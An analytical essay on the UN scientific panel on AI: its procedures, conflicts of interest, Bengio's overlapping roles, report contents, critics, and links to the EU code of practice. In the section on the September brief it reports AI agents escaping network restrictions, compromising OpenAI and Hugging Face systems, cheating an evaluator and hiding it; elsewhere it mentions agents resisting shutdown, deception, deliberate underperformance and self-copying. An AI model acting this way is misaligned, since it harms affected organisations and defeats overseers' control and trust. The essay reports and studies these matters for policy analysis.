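Tony Oweke negotiated at the UN on behalf of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Oweke wrote in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for "a vague resolution out of political expediency". The resolution does not specify how the panel should approve a report, what happens when members disagree or what to do about a member with a conflict of interest.

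At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, a plenary of all member governments sets the rules, and a smaller bureau of elected officers administers them. Oweke's bloc had wanted a light version of this for AI, in which governments could give the panel guidance on administration and governance. Richer countries "fervently opposed" anything that might let governments influence the experts. They largely prevailed, so the panel's own officers have to write the rules as well as administer them.

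A lack of rules usually helps the people who run a process from day to day. If no rule sets out how a draft becomes final, whoever keeps the draft and sets the timetable makes many small decisions about it. The panel's members are unpaid, meet mostly online and, as Oweke points out, are mostly unfamiliar with UN procedure. The co-chairs and the secretariat are better placed to make these decisions. Bengio also has the support of his institute, Mila, which announced that several members of its community had contributed to the preliminary report but didn't specify what they did.

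According to Oweke, governments did not want to entrust the panel's secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on expertise from across the UN. Gill and his office coordinate it anyway, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO, so the organisations that reviewed the candidates now support the people they helped to choose. Oweke also says governments meant the UN's role to be only administrative and logistical. The UN says the role includes "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", but that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

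The disclaimer in the preliminary report seems to reuse older text. In it, the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings. The UN advisory body used the same odd phrase in 2024, when Gill's office also ran the secretariat. Reusing a standard disclaimer doesn't affect the science, but the members seem to have inherited the wording that defines what their agreement means.

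Bengio told the Assembly that the findings themselves came from a much more collective process. The whole panel chose seven subjects for working groups, ranging from the science of AI to child safety, and members ranked the groups they wanted to join. Each group had a volunteer facilitator with no extra say over the text, and any member could read another group's drafts or attend its meetings. At a meeting in Madrid in April, the members created a smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. It met weekly, and any member could attend.

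They also agreed in Madrid on how to handle a strong objection from one member. Near the end, each member would read the whole report and either sign off on it or refuse, and the report would record any refusal, though nobody refused. "So no one can actually veto what the majority of the panel members think," Bengio said. That includes Bengio himself. At the UN, unlike on the International AI Safety Report, he seems to have had one signature among 40, plus whatever influence comes from chairing the meetings.

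Ressa warned the delegates that when 40 people have to agree, "you build toward the center". She told them to treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She evidently thought compromise had removed warnings. A member who found the report too alarming might have called it a ceiling, but none has done so publicly. She also said that when members could not support a particular wording, their dissent "stays visible". It may have been visible inside the panel, but the published report doesn't attribute any dissent to a named member.

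So far, the main source for these procedures is the co-chairs' own descriptions. On the day of the vote in February, the British representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed. At a meeting in June, the UK asked whether the methodology would be published and how panel members and non-members had divided the drafting. Neither co-chair answered the first question at the meeting, and the panel does not seem to have published any rules of procedure since.

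In May 2025, while diplomats were still negotiating the resolution, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed that the panel's working groups publish preliminary drafts as soon as they had approved them. Readers could then have compared each group's draft with the final version to see what the wider panel had softened or removed. Ressa told the Assembly that the panel instead had confidentiality arrangements and "strict limits" on who could see its documents. These restrictions make it harder for companies and governments to lobby the members while they write, but also for anyone else to check whether lobbying took place.

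### Employers, donors and declarations of interest

Developing and developed countries disagreed about keeping governments at a distance from the panel, but Oweke reports wide agreement on protecting it from large technology companies. He doubts that this will work, because four of the 40 members have their main jobs at US companies of this kind. According to the members' biographies, the four are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; Joëlle Barral, who leads research at Google DeepMind in Paris; Nickel, a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce.

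The proportion is slightly lower than on the UN advisory body, where five of the 39 worked for technology companies. But counting only employees of large American firms leaves out other commercial interests. Neznamov works for Sberbank, which develops AI, and Román Órus, the Spanish member, co-founded the AI and quantum computing company Multiverse Computing. Excluding everyone with such ties would have left the panel with fewer people who know how companies build and sell AI. The International AI Safety Report gets some of that knowledge by inviting companies to comment on drafts, while the UN panel includes company employees among its authors.

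A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report did not establish the panel's independence. They are researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, and Virginia Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed the panel. They noted that the report names its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth. It does not say how much each gave, whether the support was financial or in kind, or whether it came with conditions.

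The panel depends on such donors because of how governments set it up. In the resolution, they told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute more, on condition that their contributions "are made public". Publishing only the donors' names arguably meets that condition, but it doesn't show readers whether one donor paid for most of the work. In June, Bengio asked the Assembly to keep funding meetings like the one in Madrid, which Spain had offered to host. Because the panel has to ask governments for travel money, it is not fully independent of them, even if none of them ever comments on a draft.

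Tucker and colleagues also criticised the lack of published declarations of members' interests. The resolution required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep doing so throughout their terms, but it does not oblige the UN to publish the declarations. When the EU asked in June how the panel managed conflicts of interest, Ressa confirmed that disclosure was continuous and said that members raised concerns about undue influence with one another. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, reports that reviewers assessed the declarations before nomination and agreed on precautions where necessary, including recusal from particular discussions. Kahl, who writes about governance on his own website, thinks the panel has handled this well.

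Other scientific bodies vary considerably in how much they reveal. Tucker and colleagues compare the first three bodies in the table, including the European Medicines Agency (the EU's drug regulator).

| Body | How it handles members' interests | Source |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Publishes each member's form in a searchable database | Tucker and colleagues |
| World Health Organization | Discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports | Tucker and colleagues |
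| IPCC | Keeps individual disclosures confidential; a standing committee reviews them | Tucker and colleagues |
| International AI Safety Report | Rules of 2024 require openness about contributors' interests; the report prints affiliations | UK government; Bengio and colleagues |
| UN scientific panel | Requires disclosure before and during membership; no published declarations | UN General Assembly; Tucker and colleagues |

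Confidential declarations are not unusual, since the IPCC has them too. The more important difference is that the IPCC has a known committee to read them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to set up such a committee, with rules on recusal, and to publish each member's declaration. The committee would probably do more good than publication, because a published declaration would show that a member works for Meta, which readers can already see, but not whether that member helped write a passage about Meta's products.

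The UN has ruled out any review or approval of the panel's findings by its own staff, and the panel claims "full discretion" over the content. No government has publicly claimed to have changed a sentence. Tucker and colleagues therefore have a weaker case when they call it unclear whether governments can filter the findings, as governments do with the IPCC's summaries. They add that the transparency gaps they found are "not evidence of capture".

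The journalist Nafeez Ahmed went further in Byline Times, a British news outlet, on 25 September 2026. He alleged close ties between the panel and funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after his investigation. No other outlet appears to have confirmed the story. The acknowledgement has limited significance, because the resolution was written on the assumption that members would have conflicts, and it requires them to declare them. The allegation would be serious if members had hidden such ties, or had written about a company while depending on its backers. Readers cannot check this without published declarations and donation amounts, so the panel's defence rests largely on its own assurances. In June, Bengio told the Assembly that the panel was independent of any company, government or institution, "even the UN itself".

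### What a famous co-chair adds and costs

Oweke counts the co-chairs' Nobel Prize and Turing Award among the panel's strengths. Many governments had never heard of most of the 40 members, but delegates from every region thanked Bengio and Ressa by name in June. The prominence of some members also makes some writers suspicious. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* credits the panel with "real credentials from beyond industry" and gives Bengio as the example, but immediately brings up his advocacy on existential risk. Tucker and colleagues say they do not doubt the integrity of the panel's prominent members, but they suspect that its priorities reflect those members' research interests.

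Some governments also seemed wary. India told the co-chairs that risks "should not become the sole focus" of the panel's work, and South Korea, which had hosted the Seoul summit, asked for governance that was "evidence-driven rather than fear-driven". Neither mentioned Bengio, and India has stressed AI's benefits in every forum, so both governments might have said the same to any co-chair.

A famous appointee can therefore reduce a panel's credibility somewhat, but so far the damage looks small and mostly limited to commentators. No government has publicly cited Bengio as its reason for rejecting the panel's findings. The problem is worse because the panel hasn't published how it chose and ranked its subjects. Sceptics can't check whether a co-chair's interests shaped the result, so they have little to go on except who the co-chairs are.

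Because Bengio helped to lead both assessments and the second drew on the first, the UN report is weaker corroboration of the International AI Safety Report than a separate review of the research under different leadership would have been. At the end of the June meeting, Ressa recommended the International AI Safety Report to the delegates and said the panel had "relied upon" its synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. The panel's preliminary report also tells policymakers that they face an "evidence dilemma", a term Bengio's team had used in the earlier report. A minister who finds the same warning in both documents may mistake it for confirmation from two independent groups. The UN report is still more than a repetition, because Ressa and 38 other people had to accept the text.

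There are practical advantages too. The UK asked the co-chairs how they would avoid duplicating the International AI Safety Report, and few people are better placed to do that than Bengio. The panel has under five months to write its report, so it also makes sense to start from an existing synthesis by about a hundred experts instead of reviewing the research again.

Kahl's main concern is that no institution seems to examine how Bengio's roles affect one another. Bengio also sits on the EU's scientific panel on AI and chairs a group that advises the Canadian AI Safety Institute. In April 2025 the UK government gave notice of a £720,000 contract, awarded without competition, for Mila to supply staff for the International AI Safety Report. The first reason it gave was Mila's relationship with Bengio, the report's chair. Officials assessed the contract for conflicts of interest but have not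 published the assessment. Bengio also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute, which later awarded his non-profit, LawZero, a grant of up to £697,756. Ministers told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants, but they did not answer a question about what interests its members had declared.

Kahl describes these as questions for the institutions, not accusations against Bengio. They matter for the UN because each appointment can serve as a credential for the next. The UK cited Bengio's seat on a UN advisory board when it chose him, and the British post may then have helped him at the UN. Kahl compares this with the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for how recognition attracts more recognition. The institutions may each have independently judged him the best person available, or the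 later ones may have relied on the earlier ones' judgement.

Bengio may have held both chairs at once only briefly. Kahl found that Bengio's last documented term at the International AI Safety Report ended on 31 March 2026, four weeks after his election at the UN, and could find no renewal. If the UK appoints someone else for the third edition, readers will be able to compare two assessments with different leaders and see which warnings still appear in both.

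## What the UN scientific panel chose to write about

The 40-member UN scientific panel's first publication, a preliminary report of 1 July 2026, covered most of what AI might do to people, from forecasting droughts to producing images of child abuse. Its second, a thematic brief of 21 September, covered only loss of control, the danger Bengio warns about most. The panel had more freedom over the brief because governments had told it to assess opportunities, risks and impacts in its reports, but let it issue briefs on whatever it thought necessary.

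### Seven domains in six weeks

The members first met on 3 March. According to the panel's preliminary report, they met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The writing took only part of that time. Ressa told reporters at the launch that the members had written the report "in about a month and a half", according to an automatic UN transcript.

Three people from the United Nations University helped the panel with editing and drafting, and reported to it on matters of substance. Nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies, including UNESCO, the ITU and the human rights office. In June, the UK had asked how members and non-members divided the drafting. The acknowledgements only partly answer this, because they list names and job titles but not who wrote what.

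Some signs of haste remain. In the executive summary, the members compare the jobs of 2018 with those of 1945, but in the economics chapter, apparently citing the same finding, they compare them with those of 1940. They report the same results on AI persuasion twice. Their figures stop in May, which Ressa admitted "already feels like a while ago". These are small faults, but a group that writes this quickly has little time to argue about how much space each subject deserves, and giving each of seven domains its own short chapter was one way to avoid the argument.

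| Domain | What the members emphasised | Loss of control or catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | AI is moving from recognising patterns to acting, and tests are not keeping up | Self-improving systems, as a long-term possibility |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Specialised AI brings measurable gains where staff, infrastructure and local languages support it | None |
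| Economic implications | Gains are not automatic, and nobody knows who will capture them | None |
| Security, systems and the environment | Cyberattacks, deceptive AI, energy and water use | Loss of control is one of several "prominent risks" |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Persuasion, deepfakes and surveillance | None |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | Neglected languages, abuse images, companion chatbots | None |
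| Management, governance and reliability | Governments must decide with poor evidence and few ways to measure results | Methods for keeping control "remain underdeveloped" |

Before these chapters, the members set out eight findings that apply across the domains. Three deal with unequal power: a few companies build the leading models, the models work poorly in most of the world's languages, and most countries have little say in their development. Another finding covers human rights, and much of it is about children. Most of the discussion of loss of control is in the finding on AI agents.

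### How much of the report is about catastrophe

By a rough word count, passages on deceptive AI, evasion of oversight and loss of control make up about 6% of the preliminary report, excluding references. Adding cyberattacks and biological weapons, which could also do harm on a very large scale, brings the share to a little over a tenth. Loss of control took up between 4% and 5.5% of the pages in each of the three main texts of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, so the UN panel gives the subject about as much space. A paragraph on possible catastrophes takes up about a tenth of the preliminary report's executive summary, which more people will read.

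The wording in that paragraph is restrained. The members wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Their first example is novices using AI for fraud, hacking, disinformation or biotechnology. They then state that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions. They never mention extinction, and they use "catastrophic" only once more in the main text, at the end of the finding on agents, where they want societies to avoid building systems that could do such harm.

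Ressa had already told the General Assembly that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". At the launch she attributed this to the need for agreement among 40 people. The most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, she said, so the report contained "the minimum we all agree on". Her explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the panel can check it without seeing the drafts.

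The UN panel was less guarded about loss of control than Bengio's other team. Every edition of the International AI Safety Report records that some experts find loss of control implausible. The UN panel has a mandate to document scientific disagreement, yet in July it left this one out and wrote that the risk of losing control of "one or more AI agents" grows significantly as systems gain more freedom to act. The omission is more defensible because losing control of a single agent need not be a catastrophe, and fewer people would dispute that it could happen.

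The co-chairs went further than the report in their own statements. In a press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quoted Bengio as saying that there is no scientific guarantee against catastrophic harm from increasingly capable AI, whether the systems act alone or malicious people misuse them. In the report, the missing guarantee concerned whether agents would follow instructions. Bengio's claim is broader but hard to dispute, since scientists can rarely guarantee that something will never happen. Ressa's statement was stronger still, although Bengio is the co-chair who researches catastrophic risk. She called the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" too high.

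News outlets chose their own emphasis rather than simply repeating Bengio's line. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, opened its story with the warning that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, then described systems that had resisted attempts to shut them down. This restates the report's point about instructions in somewhat stronger words. UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) instead took its headline from Secretary-General Guterres and opened with the launch of a global assessment. Two outlets are too few to generalise from, but Rudaw's story shows how a subject that fills 6% of a report can become the main thing a reader hears about it.

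Each co-chair also used the launch briefing to expand on a favourite subject. Asked about urgency, Bengio spent most of his answer on the possibility that AI systems will design their own successors, each version faster and better than the last. He called himself agnostic about whether this would happen, but saw it as his role "to raise a warning here that this could happen and we're not ready". The members had given this feedback loop a few sentences in the report. Ressa talked about lies, failing newspapers and social media platforms. She also pointed reporters to what she called the report's "strongest directional claim", a passage on her subject in the chapter on human rights and democracy. There the members came closest to telling governments what to do, writing that the most urgent shift required is from moderating content to regulating the design of persuasive systems.

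Reporters still asked for recommendations. One from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Another, from AFP, suggested that the IPCC had described climate science for years without much effect, and that the AI panel might repeat the mistake. Bengio replied that truth and preferences are different, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He added that members were free to take part in policy debates outside the panel, as he and Ressa do.

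### The evidence dilemma

The UN panel's clearest borrowing from Bengio's other report, the International AI Safety Report, is the evidence dilemma. The January 2025 edition used the term to describe the risks governments run both by acting early and by waiting for proof. The UN panel cites the 2026 edition, which kept the idea.

The UN version leans more towards acting early. In their executive summary, the members describe only one danger, that the evidence may arrive too late. They mention the opposite danger, making decisions "with insufficient scientific grounding", in half a sentence of the governance chapter, and do not repeat the warning that hasty measures may become entrenched even if they don't work. Elsewhere they call the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", after listing ways to get evidence sooner. Researchers could test AI systems on realistic tasks instead of quizzes,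 learn to inspect what happens inside a model, and keep monitoring systems after release.

Both co-chairs discussed the evidence dilemma at the launch. Ressa said that policy fails when it waits for evidence and also when it acts without it. Bengio said that governments face "what has been called an evidence dilemma", but did not mention that his own team had used the term. He also applied it to employment, a subject far removed from catastrophic risk. He explained that studies of AI's effect on jobs take a year or two, and that the technology has changed by the time they appear. Guterres told governments "do not wait", a conclusion the panel could not draw itself.

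A framing from the first full edition of Bengio's report had thus become a premise of the UN's own assessment within 18 months. This is a modest form of agenda-setting, because it affects how governments think about timing but leaves open what they should do. A government that opposes regulation could cite the same dilemma as a reason to gather more evidence. Bengio's role is unusually easy to trace because the assessment cites his report.

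### A brief on loss of control

In July the members named several subjects for future briefs, "including but not limited to" the environment, child safety, whether governance instruments work, and the use of AI in fields such as space, the courts and financial markets. Ressa told reporters about a "big discussion" of children and said the members had talked about a brief on them. The first brief came out twelve weeks later and was about loss of control, which was not among the subjects named in July.

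An incident at two AI companies prompted the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to write *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which summarises it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got past restrictions on their network access and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and no human directed the individual steps.

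The panel chose the subject itself, and there is no sign that a government asked for it. It probably did so between early July, when its published plans still pointed elsewhere, and August, since the brief draws on both companies' disclosures and on an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The panel did not explain in its press release or on the brief's web page who had proposed the subject, or whether some members would have preferred to start with children. It adapted part of the brief from a text by Bengio, the co-chair with the strongest interest in loss of control, and Qinghua Lu, one of the few other members who had worked on AI safety.

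The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly's High-Level Week. It presumably published the brief before it had finished editing so that those leaders would notice it.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, mainly finds that stopping this incident does not assure that people will keep control of more capable agents. The panel draws two lessons. The obvious one is that somebody overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not advancing as fast as capabilities. The second, which worries the panel more, is that today's training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. If that is right, faster work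 on safeguards may not be enough, because future agents might understand the safeguards and plan around them.

Bengio said the incident combined three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said researchers had "long warned" of these. His own team had listed only the first two in January 2025 and added something close to the third in February 2026. The incident, which he said took place "in a real system, not a laboratory", helped bring all three into his other report seven months later.

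The remaining findings concern governance. AI failures can cross company and national borders, and no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. The panel suggests that AI safety may now be a matter of collective security as well as of how companies are run. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, including incident reporting and independent scrutiny, and presents them as options rather than recommendations.

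The publicity dropped that distinction. In the press release, Lu said "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a story from the UN's news service, presented the whole brief as a call for action. Its first sentence used the panel's most dramatic word, "unravelling", which the press release had applied to the traditional model of safeguarding.

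The panel was more careful about the future. It declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, or to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. It wrote that some experts consider "human marginalisation or extinction" plausible while others dismiss them as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes the passage critically. The passage adds two things missing from the July report, extinction and the disagreement over loss of control. It also pairs extinction with marginalisation, as Bengio's January 2025 report and his October 2023 paper with Mindermann and others had done, which suggests that somebody drafting the brief had those texts in mind.

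### Complaints about the emphasis

A week after the preliminary report appeared, Tucker and colleagues asked why the panel had emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and given "much thinner treatment" to inequality and the harms of existing systems. They wrote that these emphases "mirror the research agendas" of some of the panel's most prominent members, and asked the panel to explain how it had ranked its subjects.

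The panel devotes far more of its report to inequality, children and human rights than to loss of control over AI. It reports that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a sentence about intravenous treatment. The panel warns that errors of this kind could kill people.

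Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case if they mean prominence. The first of eight cross-cutting findings in the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. On its web page for the report, the panel gives a similar "central warning" that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities. It could have given this prominence to the concentration of AI in two countries, for which its evidence is at least as good.

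They are also right that members' research agendas influenced the report, but experts tend to write about what they know, and catastrophic risk, Bengio's subject, was one of several topics to benefit. The panel relies heavily on a study co-written by Anna Korhonen, its Finnish member, for its claims about neglected languages, and it supports a related point with work led by Tuka Alhanai, the member from the United Arab Emirates. It also devotes a full page to why chatbots produce fluent but false statements, with a diagram adapted from an article co-written by Bernhard Schölkopf, a German member.

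They also noted that the panel warns against letting developers assess their own systems but then relies on evidence from developers and people close to them. This is fair, particularly of the passage on cyberattacks, which relies on Anthropic's own account of what its Mythos model could do. Another complaint was that the panel dwells on the weakness of governance when laws in the EU and China, among other instruments, are already in operation. The panel had written that most of the instruments needed "already exist" and that the open question was how to apply them. But it had also described existing institutions as a poor fit for AI agents, so a reader could get either impression.

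Eryk Salvaggio, whose article in Tech Policy Press questioned Bengio's advocacy, focused on the panel's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", which he compared with earlier official definitions. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with varying autonomy, but the OECD dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored the idea that somebody designs these systems. The panel's definition leaves it out, along with any mention of objectives.

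Salvaggio thinks this omission affects the whole report. For instance, the members write that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", without mentioning that companies trained them to please users and then released them. He worries that countries without their own AI experts will copy the definition and overlook who is responsible. He suggests the IPCC as a better model, since it attributes global warming to human activity and remains a scientific body.

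Salvaggio also sees Bengio's concern with existential risk in the definition, and argues that such warnings serve as free advertising for AI companies. But his own comparison suggests another source, since the OECD had removed human designers from its definition almost three years earlier. The members also address the role of companies in places. They call AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable", and note that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Salvaggio himself praises a line that traces harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". His criticism is more useful as advice to the drafters than as an explanation of Bengio's influence on the text.

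Others wanted the panel to say more about economics. The Manushya Foundation, an advocacy group, complained that the panel listed age checks, restrictions on features and legal incentives as ways to protect children from chatbots but left out what the foundation considers the root cause, the profit companies make from engagement. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) used the panel's findings about concentrated power to criticize the UN itself.

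### Misalignment or corporate negligence

The September brief drew sharper criticism. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson accused the panel of treating corporate misbehaviour as a technical mystery. They asked why the panel chose to begin with this incident, and why it presented AI agents as a new class of risk when insecure design and poor oversight are familiar problems.

The critics argue that the system did not fail, because harmful shortcuts are the logical route for agents given a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. Since a company created these conditions, they see holding it liable as the natural response, and one that would justify action without relying on a contested account of catastrophe. The panel discusses civil liability but raises difficulties about proving causation, deciding what counts as reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm.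 The critics say the panel spends most of its effort on alignment and technical controls.

The critics also object to the panel's language. The panel explains in a note that it uses words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for behaviour, without implying a humanlike mind. Yet elsewhere it compares the agents' written reasoning to a pattern from human psychology, and describes agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward to benefit the group. The critics regard such reasoning as text that is plausible given the training data and context, not as a record of intentions.

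Part of this dispute is about words. AI researchers use "misalignment" for cases where developers reward the wrong thing and an agent learns to take harmful shortcuts, so the critics' account of the incident is fairly close to the panel's. The panel didn't excuse the companies. It put neglected cybersecurity first among the lessons, and in the same note on language it traced the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment".

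The two approaches could support each other. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would want to know whether the developer's training methods tend to produce agents that break rules, and the brief collects evidence on that. But liability works best when the damage is limited and the victims can take the company to court, and the panel is partly worried about cases in which neither is true.

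The critics are more persuasive about what readers will conclude. A minister who reads that safeguards are "unravelling" because agents may develop goals of their own will probably think first of research funding, and only later, if at all, of legal liability. The ban on recommendations makes this worse, because the panel can describe liability as an option with certain difficulties but can't say that governments should overcome them.

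The panel does not appear to have answered any of these critics by name, but its brief partly met two of their earlier requests. The panel added the note on language two months after Salvaggio complained about describing machines as if they lie and learn, and it set out the disagreement over extinction after Tucker and colleagues asked it to make disagreements visible. It may have made both changes for its own reasons. The panel has not explained how it chooses its subjects, as requested, and starting with loss of control made that omission more noticeable.

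### Geneva and the Security Council

Governments had five days to read the preliminary report before the Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July. Ressa had told reporters that the "prescribing happens next week in Geneva", and the panel expected more than 30 of its members to attend.

The second day focused mainly on legal responsibility for harm, according to *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?* (Johnson, 2026). Sonia Livingstone, presenting the panel's findings on children, said that across the 11 countries studied, up to one child per classroom reported that somebody had used AI to make sexually explicit deepfakes of them. She also said that reports of AI-generated abuse material to an American hotline had risen exponentially.

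The Dialogue therefore took up some of the panel's subjects, but the best documented are accountability and child safety, not loss of control. Governments were discussing legal responsibility within a week of receiving the report, which somewhat weakens the fear that the panel's emphasis would distract them from the people responsible for AI. It is harder to show that the report caused this discussion, because human rights had been among the Dialogue's suggested themes since the resolution of August 2025.

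The meeting did not settle how to manage the most serious risks. In November, Guterres was still asking governments to agree on a framework for doing so. They will have another opportunity at the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027. The panel is preparing its next annual report for that meeting.

The Security Council met in New York in September, two days after the panel released its brief, to discuss AI and international security. This was a better opportunity to raise loss of control. Bengio attended, according to a photo caption in the October article by Tucker and colleagues, but the caption does not show whether he spoke or whether any government mentioned the brief.

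The Council almost certainly did not call the meeting because of the panel's brief, which was only two days old. But the panel may have timed the brief for the meeting, and its remark about collective security uses the Council's vocabulary. The remark also came close to the limit of the panel's mandate, since the General Assembly had barred it from addressing military AI. If the timing was deliberate, Bengio and his colleagues chose a good moment to raise loss of control with the UN's most powerful body. The Council does not seem to have used the panel's terms in any resolution or statement since.

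## Whether the reports reached EU, Californian and British AI policy

Rules for companies are better evidence of a panel's influence than summit declarations, which governments can sign easily, because someone has to decide which dangers the companies must deal with. Since 2025, an EU code of practice and a Californian law have both included loss of control among those dangers. However, legislators in both places had written about the subject before Bengio's team published anything.

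### Bengio as a drafter in Brussels

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but gives little detail on how. Legislators left that to a code of practice. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter describe it as a voluntary tool in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a Future of Life Institute website. A company can show that it is obeying the Act by following the code, but if it refuses, it has to satisfy the regulator in some other way.

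The Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. Yoshua Bengio chaired the third, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the first two International AI Safety Reports, was one of his two vice-chairs. Both men signed the drafts in those roles, including the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025). The other vice-chair, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had advised British ministers and helped to set up the UK's AI Safety Institute. Marietje Schaake, a rapporteur of the UN advisory body, chaired the fourth group. The same few people were therefore assessing the evidence and drafting obligations in overlapping months.

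The groups divided the work by stage. According to the biographies reproduced in Sharing4Good's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place*, Bengio's group dealt with technical risk mitigation, or what a company should do about a risk once it has found one. The second group, led by the Austrian researcher Matthias Samwald, was responsible for the list of risks and started from a proposal by the AI Office. So Bengio did not decide alone to include loss of control, and he may not have had the largest part in the decision. The leaders of the second, third and fourth groups later took joint responsibility for the whole safety chapter.

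The chairs wrote each draft, collected comments and revised it. They received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission. They also ran interactive polls of participants, presented their work to EU bodies and held separate workshops for the companies that build the models. Campaign groups did not have this kind of access, although the Commission promised to share the workshop minutes with all participants. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code to 10 July 2025. The code then needed approval from the Commission and the member states, which it received within weeks.

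### What the code requires on loss of control

The final safety chapter in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists four risks that every company signing it must assess, whatever its own view of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The chairs defined loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They named possible causes, including deception, self-replication, resistance to having its goals changed, and models that create or improve other models on their own.

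For each risk, a company has to work out how the harm could come about, test the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. It sets a limit in advance on the risk it will accept, defined partly by what the model can do. If a model exceeds that limit, the company has to add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model. It also gives the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model safe enough to release.

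Some of the detailed duties make little sense unless one takes loss of control seriously. Companies must reduce the chance that a model deliberately underperforms in tests. Their security measures must guard against a model that tries to copy out its own parameters or sabotage the company's systems, much as they would guard against a disloyal employee. If a model does copy out its parameters, the company has five days to report it.

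The main weakness is that each company sets the standard it has to meet. The law firm Paul Weiss observed in its briefing *EU Commission publishes its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the final version had "stripped back" the detail on risk frameworks and relied more on general principles. Even so, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might influence expectations elsewhere.

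OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and Meta refused. In 2026, less than a year after OpenAI signed, its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Commission could not yet impose fines, because the Act delayed that power until August 2026, and the agents were still in training and testing, when the code's requirements are lighter.

### Recital 110

The Act itself already covered some of this. Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, lists risks that "international approaches" had identified as needing attention, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. Governments had used the exact phrase about control in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023.

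EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, and the European Parliament adopted it the following March, two months before Bengio's interim report, so the report cannot be the source of the recital. Any influence catastrophic-risk researchers had on it came by other means. Bengio had reviewed the British discussion paper for Bletchley, and the Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn co-founded, had lobbied the EU to cover general-purpose models since before the release of ChatGPT. Tallinn is more likely to have influenced European law through that lobbying than through his seat on the UN advisory body.

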